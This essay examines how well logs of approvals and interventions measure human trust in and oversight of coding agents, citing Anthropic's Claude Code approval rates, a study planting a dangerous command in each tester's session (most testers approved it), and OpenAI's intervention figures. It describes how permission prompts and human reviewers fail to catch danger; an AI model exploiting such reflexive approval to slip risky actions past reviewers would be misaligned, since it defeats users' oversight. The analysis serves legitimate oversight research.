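Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. The company thinks this suggests that many people are clicking by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't show it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests if only five in every thousand were dangerous. Users do pay attention to some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, although a rejected plan may be sensible and just not what the user wanted.

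To find out whether people notice danger, researchers need requests with a known correct answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The other 910 would all count as over-reliance in the earlier table of appropriate reliance. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

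The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic published these figures to support a product change that replaced most permission requests with an automatic check. Still, the experiment shows that an approval rate is weak evidence of whether people read what they approve.

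The drop from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. Testers may have grown tired, wanted to finish, or concluded after 50 harmless requests that the agent was safe. The last would be a gain in trust of the kind that Guo and Yang's model predicts. Asking some of them to rate the agent just before the dangerous request would have shown whether their trust had risen.

Refusals also complicate the comparison between new and experienced users, because refusing a request is another way to correct the agent. If a turn contains ten requests and the user refuses each with a 3% probability, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Ten requests per turn is an assumption, and refusals probably cluster in difficult turns, which would make the true figure lower. But if refusals counted as interventions, new users could intervene more often than experienced ones.

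Changes to the product can also distort the record. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, unless users had already chosen another setting. The share of sessions without manual approval should have jumped that week, even if users' trust in the agent had not changed. A researcher using this share to track trust would have to treat the periods before and after the change separately, or study only people who had chosen their own setting.

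### One figure from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. It reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long each task would take a person, not how long the agent ran. An automated classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. The company doesn't define an intervention, so the term could include anything from a one-word reply to a complete change of approach.

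OpenAI and two news articles use the figure to make claims about agents' capability. OpenAI presents it as evidence that agents still need a lot of human steering to succeed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* similarly treats it as a sign that agents need frequent help with difficult tasks, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cites it as a limit on their autonomy.

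Fortune (2026) gives the figure straight after OpenAI's assurance that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to deploy systems, so it reads as evidence of human oversight. Fortune also says, mistakenly, that the tasks took the agents four to eight hours. Someone who used interventions to measure trust could instead conclude that OpenAI's researchers don't trust their agents with half a day's work.

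These readings differ on what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. Suppose that 55 of 100 successful tasks involved an intervention, and that the company ran those 55 again without any. If 50 failed, the agents had needed the help in those tasks. If 50 succeeded, most of the interventions had been unnecessary for success, and people could have intervened out of distrust, habit, impatience or a preference for doing the work another way.

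The oversight interpretation needs different evidence. An intervention shows that somebody was paying attention at that moment, but in the other 45 tasks, a researcher might have read every line and found nothing to correct, or might not have been watching. The figure also covers only successful tasks. Oversight matters most when an agent is failing, so the intervention rate on failed tasks would be at least as informative.

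Long tasks also give people more chances to intervene. If a researcher had a 12% chance of stepping in for each hour of estimated human work, the chance of at least one intervention would be 12% for a one-hour task and 1 − 0.88⁶, or about 54%, for a six-hour task. The chance would rise even though the researcher was no more suspicious of the agent on long tasks and the agent needed no more help per hour.

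### Why someone pressed "approve"

A log can record which command a developer approved and how many seconds it took. Suppose four developers each approve the same dangerous command after two seconds, for different reasons:

| Reason | The developer's situation | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Believes that the agent wouldn't propose anything harmful | A trust rating given before the request |
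| Haste | Has doubts, but also a deadline in an hour | A question about time pressure, or the same person's approvals on a quiet day |
| Fatigue | Would have objected that morning | A tiredness rating, or a similar request after a break |
| Ignorance | Doesn't know what the command does | Asking for an explanation of the command before it runs |

Only the first developer shows high trust in the agent. Each cause needs a different remedy, as it did with the two supervisors who missed a reef for different reasons.

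There is evidence that developers approve code they do not fully understand. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they did this. The survey can't show which came first. Heavy supervision may tire developers until they stop reading the code, or those who struggle to follow the code may find supervision harder.

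The same survey asked what would lead developers to grant agents more autonomy. Two-thirds of the answers mentioned reliability, as a performance-based model would predict. But 59% asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or changes that are easy to undo. One developer wanted to be able to revert every change cleanly. Someone who gets that feature may switch to automatic approval the same day because mistakes would do less harm, without thinking any better of the agent. Being able to take over easily reassured the Tesla users in a similar way.

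Some supervision also happens before an agent starts work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. Besides watching agents work, developers planned tasks with them and set lists of forbidden actions. A developer who spends an hour on the plan and blocks every risky command may then let the agent run all afternoon. A log of interruptions would make this developer look more trusting than a colleague who gave the agent a vague instruction and had to correct it repeatedly.

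The interviews and the survey collected people's reasons, but the companies' logs recorded the behaviour of different people. The study of 17 commuters collected both from the same drivers, and software companies could do something similar with many more users. An agent could ask one question immediately after each approval or interruption in a small random sample, such as why the user had acted or what they thought the command would do. With enough users, each person would rarely see a question, so this would interrupt work much less than a questionnaire. The answers would show how common each reason is among all users, but estimating one developer's trust from week to week would still require asking that developer many times.
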